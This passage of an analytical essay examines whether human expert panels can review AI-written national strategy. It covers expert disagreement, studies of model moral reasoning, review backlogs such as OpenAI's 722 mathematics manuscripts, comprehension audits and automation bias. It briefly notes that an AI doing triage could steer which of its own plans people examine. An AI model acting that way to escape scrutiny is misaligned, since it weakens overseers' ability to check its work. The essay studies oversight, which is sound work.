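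These two figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. If each accepts a share *x* of the papers and the other rejects half of these, the committees disagree on *x*/2 + *x*/2 = *x* of the papers. Two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would disagree on 2 × ¼ × ¾, or 37.5 per cent. So the committees agreed more often than they would have by chance, though not by much.

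The two committees agreed more often on rejections than on acceptances. Each rejected three-quarters of the papers, and the other accepted only about one in six of those. But that is largely because both committees rejected most papers. If panels endorsed most of the plans they saw, they would agree more often on endorsements, and a government shouldn't take that agreement as a sign that the endorsements are right.

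### Philosophers

Philosophers can judge the argument that connects the claims. They check whether the words keep the same meaning throughout, whether the plan states the premises it relies on, and whether it answers the strongest objection.

The halt plan has a flaw of this kind. Its forecast gives a 30 per cent chance that a model will gain the ability to design its own successor. Its value judgement then weighs "the lower danger" against lost revenue and delayed research, and here "danger" has to mean harm to people. The plan gives no estimate of how likely the ability is to lead to harm. An AI researcher could be right to accept the forecast, and an economist right to accept the causal claim, and the argument would still be missing this step. A careful scientist might notice the gap too, but looking for such gaps is a large part of a philosopher's work.

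Carlsmith thinks philosophers often agree about which arguments are good. An early experiment with AI text tested instead whether philosophers could recognise another philosopher's work. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, further trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett, known for his work on consciousness and free will. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and then to the model, and collected four machine answers to each question without choosing the better ones. Participants saw all five answers to a question and had to pick Dennett's, so guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

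The researchers predicted that experts on Dennett would be right at least 80 per cent of the time. The 25 experts were right 51 per cent of the time. Readers of a philosophy blog, most of whom had advanced degrees in philosophy, scored 48 per cent. Members of the public, who were asked to pick out the "actual human philosopher", scored 24 per cent, which was not reliably better than guessing.

On two questions, more experts chose one of the model's answers than chose Dennett's. Asked whether anyone could build a robot with beliefs, Dennett joked that the best method is still to have a baby. Five experts chose that answer, while eleven chose one from the model that praised the robots of an MIT laboratory. Some participants said afterwards that Dennett's real answer seemed to conflict with his early work, and Dennett wished he had added a sentence to the answer. The experts did best on questions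 about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, partly for the trivial reason that Dennett called them "Dave" and "Jerry" while the model mostly used their surnames.

This test measured whether experts could tell who wrote an answer. Schwitzgebel and colleagues used it as an indirect measure of quality because philosophical quality is hard to measure directly. An expert who chose the robot laboratory answer may have thought it more typical, or better. GPT-3 is also very old for a language model, and the answers were only a paragraph long. Still, even that model could imitate a philosopher's manner well enough to mislead people who had read over a thousand pages of his work. This gives a panel reason to be careful, because a strategic output may read like good philosophy without containing any.

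Eric Schwitzgebel, one of the three researchers, has since argued that readers should care who wrote a text. He thinks philosophy journals should reject AI-written submissions, according to Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*. He grants that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But readers don't have time to check every argument, so they need evidence about which ones deserve the effort, and one written by a human expert is more likely to. He also thinks experts' choice of words reflects sensitivities they may not know they have. Someone who only approves a machine's draft tends to accept approximate words where a writer would have searched for the right ones.

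Dale E. Miller replied in the comments that this helps with a random paper from the internet, but that publication in a leading journal such as *Ethics* is such strong evidence that authorship then matters much less. Another commenter answered that published papers vary greatly in quality, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far longer than any referee. Eli Alshanetsky accepted Schwitzgebel's point about expert wording but worried that nobody can publicly verify who wrote a text, so a journal that required human authorship would have to rely on pledges and editors' hunches.

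Miller seems right that good review can make up for not knowing how far to trust an author's name. This raises the stakes for panel review, because the panel knows that a machine wrote the strategy, so it can't take any reassurance from authorship and must supply all the scrutiny itself. Schwitzgebel's remark about approving drafts also applies to the panel. A philosopher who reads "the lower danger" and nods has scrutinized the phrase much less than one who tries to write the sentence herself and finds that she doesn't know what to put.

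A reader of the same article described a related problem. When he found a passage by a human author hard to follow, he used to assume that it made sense and was worth the effort, but he couldn't assume this about a difficult passage from an AI. Panel members will often face the same problem, and they'll have to decide how long to spend on a baffling paragraph before they report that they can't assess it.

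### Ethicists

An ethicist can ask whom the plan affects, which of its effects matter morally, and how much weight each should get. The standard for a good answer is harder to state than in the sciences. Ethicists can object that a judgement ignores some group, treats similar cases differently or depends on a false factual belief. Even after considering those objections, two competent ethicists may weigh the same considerations differently.

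Several researchers have compared the moral reasoning of models with that of people. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with six models from 2024 and 2025. In the first, the models and some members of the public answered questions about 12 short moral scenarios from earlier studies. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs, judging which "participant" had best identified the morally important features, weighed them, given reasons, reached a clear conclusion and noticed missing information. The neutral wording of the questions suggests that these judges were not told which answers came from machines. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of these criteria. GPT-4o was the best at identifying important features, and the fitted scores imply that its answer would beat the human one about 58 per cent of the time.

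The researchers suspected that the scenarios had made the task too easy. Writers of moral scenarios normally leave out irrelevant details and use words such as "steal" or "lie", which make the moral issue obvious. For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new scenarios that avoided such words and placed the important features among irrelevant details. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than the public at finding those features. The weakest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would beat the human answer about 41 per cent of the time. The gap is modest, but it matters because the papers a government receives resemble the second set of scenarios more than the first. For example, an annex to the halt plan might mention, without labelling it a moral issue, that inspectors will read employees' private messages. An ethicist is on the panel to notice such details.

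The second experiment also included answers from professional philosophers, most of them with doctorates. The raters did not judge them significantly better than the public's answers on any question. Training in moral philosophy may add little to judgement about everyday cases, or the raters, who were also members of the public, may not have been able to recognise what it adds. The researchers had also picked the best of several human answers for each scenario, so the philosophers were competing with good lay answers. The study gives a government some reason to doubt that ethicists are better judges than other thoughtful people, though all its scenarios were about dealings between individuals, not public policy.

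Seth Lazar, who worked on that study, has since defended the models. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas for which professional philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. Models' ordinary written answers covered about 60 to 75 per cent of those points. Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison unfair, because a good analysis selects what matters rather than mentioning everything. They asked the models to write lists instead, as the philosophers had. On 100 dilemmas, the lists from three leading models covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points. In a further comparison with 11 models, points that only the models listed outnumbered points that only the philosophers listed by more than two to one.

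These numbers call for caution because AI judges decided whether two points matched. One of them, GPT-5.4, was also among the 11 models in the further comparison, where it had the best ratio. And LLaMA 3.1 8B, a very small model, covered 86 per cent of the philosophers' points with its list, more than the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its ordinary analyses were far worse (54 per cent against 72). Either the judge accepted loose matches or listing moral considerations is easy. If it is easy, a panel should leave the list to a model, so that its ethicists can concentrate on how much each item should count and on facts that nobody has yet recognised as moral considerations. The two papers conflict less than they appear to, because someone had already written up the MoReBench cases as dilemmas.

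Zhu and Lazar also cite a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues, which found that a language model can rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. Ratings of perceived expertise can't distinguish advice that is expert from advice that only seems expert because it is fluent and thorough.

### The same verdict for different reasons

An ethicist may agree with an AI's conclusion and still disagree with most of the reasoning behind it. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to judge 500 short moral cases and, for 300 of them, to choose their reasons from a fixed list. Three people judged each case, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched their majority verdict in 88 or 89 per cent of cases.

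In one case, someone asks a driver whether he is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and he says no, because he stole the car. The three human judges and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the three people called it irrelevant, since stealing a car has no bearing on whether one owes the toll, while every model's stated reason was that it was morally wrong. The models' answers focused on the most shocking fact in the story and missed its connection to the question. The same pattern held across cases about duties and excuses, where people's most common reason was that the excuse was irrelevant and the models' was that something was morally wrong. The models' reasons also cited promises much less often.

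The researchers measured how far two judges' reasons overlapped by dividing the number of reasons both had chosen by the number either had chosen. For everyday wrongs, the overlap averaged 0.35 between a person and a model and 0.42 between two people. For duties, the figures were 0.24 and 0.27. So people disagreed with the models about reasons only slightly more than they disagreed with one another. The leading models overlapped more with each other, at 0.69 for everyday wrongs and 0.48 for duties, so a government that consults three of them may get much the same reasons from each. The human judges came from a pool of only five people with a similar Central European background.

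Reviewers who agree on a decision for different reasons can disagree later, when the evidence changes. Suppose an ethicist and the AI both recommend the halt. She recommends it because the danger falls on people who never agreed to bear it, while the AI recommends it because the expected losses exceed the cost. Three months later, new evidence cuts the estimated danger by two-thirds. The AI's reasoning now implies that the halt should end, but hers may well support continuing it, since the people in danger still haven't agreed to bear it. A cabinet told only that both recommended the halt would not foresee this disagreement.

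### Agreement about strategic advice

Strategy draws on all of these disciplines, but a government might prefer to ask people who make strategic decisions for a living. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, asked 16 practising managers to rate an AI's answers to ten business decisions. In one scenario, a company has built an AI companion that relieves loneliness but makes some users emotionally dependent. The AI had to choose between expanding fast, growing more slowly with limits and warnings, and requiring medical oversight. It chose slower growth. The managers scored each answer from 1 to 5 on whether it respected the stated constraints, whether they agreed with it, how well it was justified, and how easily someone could act on it.

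The researchers then measured how similarly each pair of managers had ranked the answers, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The average over all 120 pairs was 0.16. Some pairs agreed closely (0.88), while others had weakly opposed rankings (−0.24).

Most of the managers liked most of the advice, and their average score was 4.58 out of 5. But they couldn't agree on which answers were better than others, which is what a decision-maker with two competing plans needs to know. When nearly every score is a 4 or a 5, small differences in taste or mood can change the whole ranking.

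In the same study, three management academics classified 15 of the tasks by type of decision and by the kinds of ambiguity they contained, and agreed 82 per cent of the time. As one would expect, agreement was higher than it was for ratings of how wise a decision was, because sorting tasks into defined categories is fairly clear-cut and leaves less room for interpretation.

An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the managers' average ranking at 0.72, and the researchers concluded that it tracked expert opinion better than the experts tracked one another. The comparison flatters the machine, because an average of 16 people is a much steadier target than any one person. If every pair of managers correlates at 0.158, one manager's expected correlation with the average of the other fifteen is:

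0.158 × √15 / √(1 + 14 × 0.158) ≈ 0.34

So the fair comparison is roughly 0.72 against 0.34. The machine still comes out ahead, but by less than in the published figures. It was also much stricter, giving an average score of 3.53. On whether the answers respected the stated constraints, the closest of the four points to a factual question, the machine gave 3.20 and the managers gave 4.66. The study doesn't establish who was right. If the machine was, the managers missed a lot of broken constraints.

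When managers judge business decisions, most of them at least want the company to survive and make money. Members of a panel on the halt may not share even a rough aim like that, so a government should probably expect them to agree less than these managers did.

### Why value questions have no answer key

To mark an exam, a teacher needs correct answers from a source other than the students. The companies' records can supply the number of models in training, and events can show over time which of a set of forecasts were right. There is no source that everyone on the panel would accept for the value judgement in the halt plan.

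The obvious substitutes are the majority view, experts' answers and a moral theory, and all three have problems. Majorities have been confidently wrong about moral questions before, and Machidon and colleagues say explicitly that they don't treat their majority verdicts as moral truth. Kilov and colleagues draw a comparison with arithmetic, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would also predict their mistakes, and nobody would call it good at arithmetic. As for experts, Zhu and Lazar found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria in MoReBench broke the benchmark's own rule about how general a criterion should be. Philosophers also disagree about which moral theory is right, and they test theories partly by whether the results seem acceptable in particular cases.

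Value questions, such as whether the halt is worth its cost, may still have correct answers even though there is no agreed way to find them. Some answers are also worse than others. Almost anyone would consider a value judgement bad if it counted only the citizens of one city or depended on a false figure for lost revenue, and a panel can say so.

### What a split panel tells a decision-maker

Suppose seven experts vote four to three against the halt. The cabinet can't tell what to do with this result until it knows what the experts disagreed about.

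They may have disagreed about the facts. Suppose all seven think the halt is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a disaster by at least one percentage point. Four expect companies to move abroad and estimate a reduction of half a point, while three expect them to stay and estimate two points. The cabinet should find out more about whether companies would move, because good evidence could lead the two groups to agree.

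Or they may have disagreed about values. Suppose all seven agree that the halt would lower the chance of a disaster by one percentage point and delay a valuable medical treatment by six months. Three would accept the delay for half a point, but four would want at least two points. The vote is again four to three against, but another study of relocation would probably achieve nothing, because it could raise the estimate from 1 point to 1.5 without changing any votes.

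The cabinet can still learn a lot from the second panel. All seven oppose the halt if the true reduction is below half a point, and all seven support it if the reduction is two points or more. The answer depends on whose values the cabinet adopts only if the reduction falls between those figures. The cabinet should therefore pay for another study only if it has a real chance of moving the estimate out of that range.

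On the value question, the panel's vote mostly reflects who was invited, and one different appointment could have reversed it. A unanimous vote has the same weakness if the officials who chose the panel picked people who think alike. Four votes out of seven do not mean that there is a 57 per cent chance that the halt is wrong. The experts can tell the cabinet which weights lead to which decision, but the cabinet has to choose the weights and defend them to the people who will live with the result.

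## Whether review can keep pace with the system

Suppose a panel needs three weeks to judge a strategy properly. An AI system could write a new strategy every day, so even a skilled panel may fall behind.

### A panel that reviews 17 strategies a year

A review panel works like the queue at a passport office. Work arrives at one rate and the staff clear it at another. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the condition for keeping up as:

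V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that arrive for review in a period, L is the time needed to examine one properly, and C is the reviewer time available in that period. If V × L stays above C, the institution has to let work wait, review only a sample, or approve some of it without reading it properly.

At three weeks per strategy, the panel reviews about 17 a year. The system produces 365, so the panel covers less than 5 per cent of them.

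If every strategy has to wait its turn, 348 are waiting after the first year, and the panel needs another 20 years to read them. A plan to halt the training of frontier models would be useless by then. Waits can be long even when the panel can review strategies faster than they arrive. If requests arrive at random and keep the panel busy 90 per cent of the time (about 16 strategies a year), standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 13.5 weeks before a review starts.

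The panel could clear the backlog by cutting its review time from three weeks to one day. But Naito cites evidence from patent offices that when promotions reduce the hours examiners get for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

Or the panel could spend its three weeks on each of 17 strategies chosen at random. Suppose 5 per cent of the system's strategies are flawed, which is about 18 a year. The chance that the sample contains at least one of them is:

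1 − 0.95¹⁷ ≈ 58 per cent

Reading a flawed strategy doesn't guarantee finding the flaw. If the panel catches half of the flaws it reads, each review has a 2.5 per cent chance of catching one, and the chance of catching at least one in a year is:

1 − 0.975¹⁷ ≈ 35 per cent

So the panel would catch nothing in about two years out of three, and on average it would stop fewer than one of the year's 18 flawed strategies.

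To read everything the system produces, the government would need 21 panels, or 147 experts if each panel has seven members, and twice as many if the system's output doubled. Naito's main result is that hiring only postpones a shortfall of reviewers when the workload grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity doesn't. If the workload grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the shortfall by 2.6 years. The argument is theoretical, and Naito has not calibrated it against any real institution.

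It also applies to bodies that anyone can submit work to, such as patent offices and journals. Naito contrasts them with a hospital whose fixed staff use AI for diagnosis, where hiring may keep pace because the institution controls the number of cases. A cabinet is more like the hospital because it chooses what to ask, and no country adopts 365 major strategies a year. But V has to include every revision the government intends to act on. If the halt plan changes each week as new data arrive, a panel that needs three weeks will always be reviewing an old version. Several ministries with their own AI advisers could also quickly fill one panel's year, even if each asked for little.

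### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Experts typically need months or even years to review a major result in mathematics. On 21 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model it had begun training on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The pace had surprised its own mathematicians. On 6 October, the company published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

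OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reported. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that an internal audit at OpenAI found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Fakti also reports that, according to a company representative, about half of the results were released without full verification.

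By late November, according to Infobae, about 42 per cent of the main results had a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thought some would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the majority without a Lean proof, because somebody has to read those.

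The reading has gone slowly. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) also quotes Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut, who found it overwhelming just to go through the abstracts, about 40 pages of them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who picked one of his favourite problems, couldn't understand the paper, and would have thrown it away as a journal editor.

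Well-written papers can also be slow to review. *K2-Horizon* (2026) observes that language models rarely make surface mistakes, so an expert may need a long time to find a fundamental flaw. When people write bad proofs, a referee often sees careless algebra and knows to slow down. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes an AI checking tool that found nontrivial mistakes in each of eleven OpenAI preprints (which may or may not be part of the October release), and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions survived revision, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), but OpenAI's internal review had missed an error in every paper.

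Lean also leaves work for people. The computer confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translated 50 theorems by hand and reviewed the translations, and an AI audit then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In the OpenAI release, a Lean label can also cover less than a reader would assume. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examined 38 groups of results and found labels for the headline result in 19, but in at least one instance the formal proof the study inspected covered only a special case.

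A government can slow the flow of AI-generated plans to its reviewers, an advantage the mathematicians lacked. OpenAI took advice on the release from AGMAI, a group of nine unpaid mathematicians with no power over any company's decisions. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group* that they don't advise OpenAI on how fast to advance its mathematical research. So they could influence how results were released but not how many there were. A panel reviewing strategy would be in the same position if officials could send it unlimited plans.

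### Software companies and open-source projects

Code review shows what reviewers do when work keeps arriving and they can't ignore it. Unlike mathematicians, who can leave a manuscript unread, programmers usually have to deal with a colleague's new code because somebody wants to use it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set a public target of doubling output, measured by the number of pull requests. These are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can examine before accepting them. Developers reached the target after about nine months of using AI tools. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that they weren't meeting the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The study's estimates for April 2026 imply that each developer was changing about 2.2 times as many lines a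 month as before.

Meanwhile, developers were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent. If they reviewed one another's code, as developers in most companies do, the amount to review more than doubled while the days available for reviewing it rose by 8 per cent. The researchers could not tell whether the extra bug fixes repaired old defects or new ones in AI-written code, so the study doesn't establish that quality fell.

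Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, measured review more directly, using public code from 224 organisations with AI projects and between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183 per cent. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46 per cent of their earlier level for pull requests with no detectable AI use, and to 36 per cent for those with it.

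If a contributor submits 2.83 times as much code and each line receives 0.46 times as many comments, the total number of comments is 2.83 × 0.46 ≈ 1.3 times what it was. For contributors who used AI, whose code rose by a median of 202 per cent, the figure is 3.02 × 0.36 ≈ 1.1. These figures are approximate because they mix medians with pooled averages. They suggest that reviewers were writing slightly more comments than before and spreading them over about three times as much code, as one would expect if C had barely changed.

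The share of pull requests that someone reviewed fell much less. For work without detectable AI use, it stayed at about 80 per cent throughout. For work with AI use, it was typically about 8 points lower, though this gap disappears if every contributor counts equally. Among 42 accounts that submitted huge numbers of changes automatically, however, the share fell below 30 per cent. So for most code, formal review continued but reviewers gave it less attention. A minister who asked only whether the panel had reviewed every strategy would not notice such a decline in attention.

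Fewer comments don't prove that reviewers understood less. AI-written code may be wordier, or may contain fewer of the small faults that reviewers like to point out. Code with no sign of AI use also drew fewer comments, which counts somewhat against these explanations, although AI probably wrote some of that code without the researchers detecting it.

### What makes strategy slower or faster to review

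Programmers can run a program and see whether it works. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, treats software as an exception because errors surface quickly and a machine can test the output. It notes that in long-range planning nobody has a correct answer to compare the plan with, and early errors compound over every later step. Mathematics also has a mechanical check. According to Mint, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to produce its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid motion, and formalising and verifying it took another 17 hours. A prediction that companies will stay in the country during a halt could not be verified in 17 hours with any amount of computing.

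Reviewing strategy is also slow because reviewers need to talk to one another. One programmer can approve a code change alone, but panel members judging whether less danger justifies delaying medical research need to hear each other's reasons, and seven busy experts may take a week to find a free afternoon. They may also need confidential records, which lawyers can take longer to release than the experts take to read. Finally, reviews of strategy go out of date. A mathematician can use a theorem she has checked for the rest of her life, but an estimate of how much computing power companies can rent abroad may be wrong within months.

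Strategy is quicker to review in other ways. A national plan might run to 30 pages of ordinary prose, while a software project can have millions of lines. One wrong sign can invalidate a proof, but a 10 per cent error in the inspectors' salaries doesn't make a halt a bad idea. Reviewers can therefore skip a lot of detail if they know which claims the decision depends on. They can also stop early if they find a serious flaw. An economist who notices on the first morning that a company could move its training abroad in two weeks has good reason to reject the six-month halt without reading the annexes.

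Bad strategies are much faster to review than good ones, because confirming one flaw is easier than ruling out all of them. As the system improves and fewer of its plans have obvious faults, the average review may take longer.

### Ways to reduce the load, and their costs

The easiest remedy is triage, or choosing which strategies deserve a full review. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, similarly suggested that OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. A panel could start with plans that a government can't reverse, or with an assumption that several plans depend on. The withdrawn manuscripts show the benefit of checking a shared assumption, since one check of the right argument would have caught the problem in all three.

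Good triage would make a panel much more likely to catch a flawed strategy. If 5 per cent of strategies are flawed, a panel that reviews 17 and catches half the flaws it reads has a 35 per cent chance of catching at least one. If officials can identify a group in which 20 per cent are flawed, that chance rises to 83 per cent. But somebody has to judge the risk before anyone has read the strategies carefully. Plans that look routine get no review, and a plan may look routine because its author has missed the danger. Having the AI do the sorting saves time but lets it influence which of its own plans people examine.

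*Random sampling* avoids this problem because nobody can predict which plans the panel will read. It is also the only unbiased way to estimate how often the system goes wrong, but 17 reviews give only a rough estimate. If the panel reads 17 random strategies and finds no flaws, as many as 16 per cent of the system's strategies could still be flawed, even if the panel never misses a flaw. A system with that flaw rate would produce a clean sample one time in twenty. If the panel catches only half of the flaws it reads, the rate could be as high as 32 per cent. Sampling works best for detecting faults that affect most of the system's work. It offers almost no protection against a single disastrous plan, which has a 95 per cent chance of not being in the sample.

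Another approach is to make a person vouch for each piece of work before it joins the queue. Eva, Hadsell and Huitt, in *Publishing Robots*, propose this for philosophy journals, which they think should publish excellent papers by AI. Under their *sponsorship model*, a human sponsor would read the AI's manuscript, check its citations, and submit it only if she thought it excellent. They also want to limit the number of papers, perhaps by having a journal review only a fixed number of AI papers a year or by letting each philosopher sponsor only one. The journal might also bar a sponsor from submitting her own work there for a year.

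In government, an official would have to put her name to any strategy she wanted the panel to consider. This should remove a lot of careless submissions, and it gives the panel someone to question. But the sponsor takes on part of the reviewing, because she has to do a small review of her own. She may also sponsor a plan because it suits her department. The limit on sponsorships also has to match the panel's capacity. If 50 officials may each sponsor one strategy a year, the panel still receives three times as many as it can read.

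A direct limit on output guarantees that the panel can keep up. Research archives and journals have already begun to ration submissions. Naito reports that arXiv, the main public archive for physics and computer science papers, limited each submitter to two a month in 2026. Naito would rather limit the estimated reviewing burden, using features such as length and number of references, because people can get around a limit on documents by packing more into each one. A strategy panel would also need to count separate claims, since a short plan can depend on many of them. Any limit excludes good work along with bad. A panel that takes 17 strategies a year may turn away the one the country needed without anyone knowing. A ministry could also avoid the limit by calling its plan a "briefing note" and acting on it without review.

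### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the people who use the AI's work, rather than the work itself. In a *comprehension audit*, an independent auditor picks an important piece of AI-assisted research and asks the people responsible to explain it, as a student defends a thesis. They get little notice, so they can't cram. They may use an AI assistant to find things in the files, but must answer the questions themselves. The meeting might last up to ninety minutes.

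The team passes if, for each important aspect, at least one person can explain it adequately. If there is a minor gap, the team passes conditionally and gets a deadline to fix it. If the team fails, any release that depends on the work has to stop until auditors confirm that someone understands the work. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to withdraw affected releases already in use. Nobody is supposed to suffer personally for failing, because people who fear for their jobs would hide what they don't know.

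The proposal is for AI laboratories, but it would also suit officials who want to act on a strategy. Before a minister orders the halt, an auditor could ask her staff why the companies would stay, what would change their minds, and which figure in the plan they trust least. If nobody can answer without asking the AI again, the government isn't ready to give the order. This audit should be much quicker than a three-week review, and it can reveal that nobody inside the government understands the plan, which a panel can miss.

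Audits also need a fairly large sample. If 25 per cent of a laboratory's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Auditors also have to be as expert as the people they question, and few such people work outside the laboratories. No laboratory has tried the scheme yet, so nobody knows whether auditors would grade consistently or whether a company would stop a profitable project.

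A more basic limitation is that people can understand a plan and still be wrong about it. Nineteenth-century physicists could have explained the aether to an auditor, though it does not exist. Bodkin and colleagues also excuse researchers from explaining what inside a model makes it behave as it does, because nobody can. This is sensible in a laboratory, but if the reasons for the halt plan's 30 per cent forecast lie inside the model, the forecast could be exempt too. Officials could then pass the audit without having to explain the figure that made them consider a halt.

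### When events do not wait

All of these remedies assume that a late decision is better than an unreviewed one, and sometimes it isn't. The halt example shows how much a delay can cost. The 30 per cent forecast covers eighteen months, or 78 weeks. If the risk is the same every week, the chance that a model becomes able to design its own successor during a three-week review is:

1 − 0.7^(3/78) ≈ 1.4 per cent

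On the earlier assumptions, 5 per cent of strategies are flawed and review catches half of those, so a review has a 2.5 per cent chance of stopping a flawed strategy. If acting too late would do as much harm as adopting a flawed strategy, the review is worth having, but not by a wide margin. Once the delay reaches about five and a half weeks, the chance of acting too late equals the chance of stopping a flawed strategy. If the strategy first has to wait 13.5 weeks in the queue, the chance of acting too late rises to about 7 per cent, and the government would do better to skip the review.

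The assumptions favour acting quickly. A halt would remove only some of the danger, and a model may be able to design its successor before it harms anyone. A 5 per cent rate of flawed strategies also looks optimistic for a kind of policy that no government has tried. If 20 per cent are flawed, review remains worthwhile for about 23 weeks. Still, the calculation supports the critics' point that most of the danger that review adds comes from the wait before it starts. A panel that is free when an urgent question arrives is therefore worth more than a fully booked one, though governments tend to dislike paying experts to be idle.

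Some people would go further and accept unreviewed advice if the AI makes fewer mistakes than officials do. Naito answers that what matters is the total number of serious failures, which can rise even as the system improves. For example, if the system halves its rate of flawed strategies to 2.5 per cent but triples the number of strategies it writes, the number of flawed ones rises from about 18 to 27 a year. This is a good reply if the AI leads the government to do more things, but a weak one if the AI replaces decisions that ministers would have made anyway, because then the number of decisions stays the same and a lower error rate means fewer failures. People who would accept unreviewed advice still have to show that the AI's error rate is lower, which seems hard to do without review.

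Rivals make the problem worse. A government whose rival acts on AI advice within a day may feel unable to spend three weeks on a panel review, and the rival may be hurrying for the same reason. Bodkin and colleagues expect AI companies to face this pressure and think the strongest answer is an outside rule that binds all of them. A government can impose such a rule on its own companies, but it would need a treaty to bind rival governments.

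Some decisions allow a compromise. A cabinet could order the halt for one month while the panel reviews the plan, and let the order lapse unless the panel endorses it. The companies would lose a month's work if the plan turned out to be bad. This wouldn't work for a decision that takes full effect on the first day, such as publishing a model's parameters for anyone to copy.

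## The evidence that reviewers defer to the machine

A panel with plenty of time can still fail to judge a strategy for itself. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and to discount evidence against it or not look for any. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation. Many later experiments come from medicine, and very few concern high-level government decisions. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which is about national security decisions, notes that experiments on automation bias rarely deal even with military uses. Most of the evidence concerns mammograms, legal puzzles and hotel reviews, so applying it to a national plan requires further argument.

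### Following wrong advice and missing what is absent

Automation bias produces two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines for clinical work. In an *error of commission*, someone follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an *error of omission*, someone fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them to. On the halt panel, an engineer whose own records suggest a 10 per cent chance would make an error of commission by signing off the system's 30 per cent. The panel would make an error of omission if the plan left out the fact that companies can rent computing power abroad and no member raised it.

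Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that studies of aviation and monitoring tasks have found both errors, even with automated systems that involved no AI. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes an explanation by Skitka and colleagues, who argued that people who receive automated cues put less effort into looking for other information and thinking about the information they have. A pilot who trusts a warning light checks the gauges less often, and so misses faults that don't trigger the light.

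The same article describes a study of heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. One in ten cases led to unnecessary drugs. This error rate is serious, though the clinicians did reject most of the computer's mistakes.

Most experiments in this field test errors of commission, because a researcher can easily plant a wrong suggestion and count the people who follow it. Errors of omission may matter more for strategy, because a reviewer can disagree with a bad forecast but has nothing in the document to remind her of an option the system left out.

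### Effort, workload and a good record

People defer more when disagreeing takes more effort. The safety report by Bengio and colleagues describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Objecting to a plan also takes more effort on most panels, because a reviewer can endorse it with a signature but has to write a dissent and defend it to six colleagues to oppose it.

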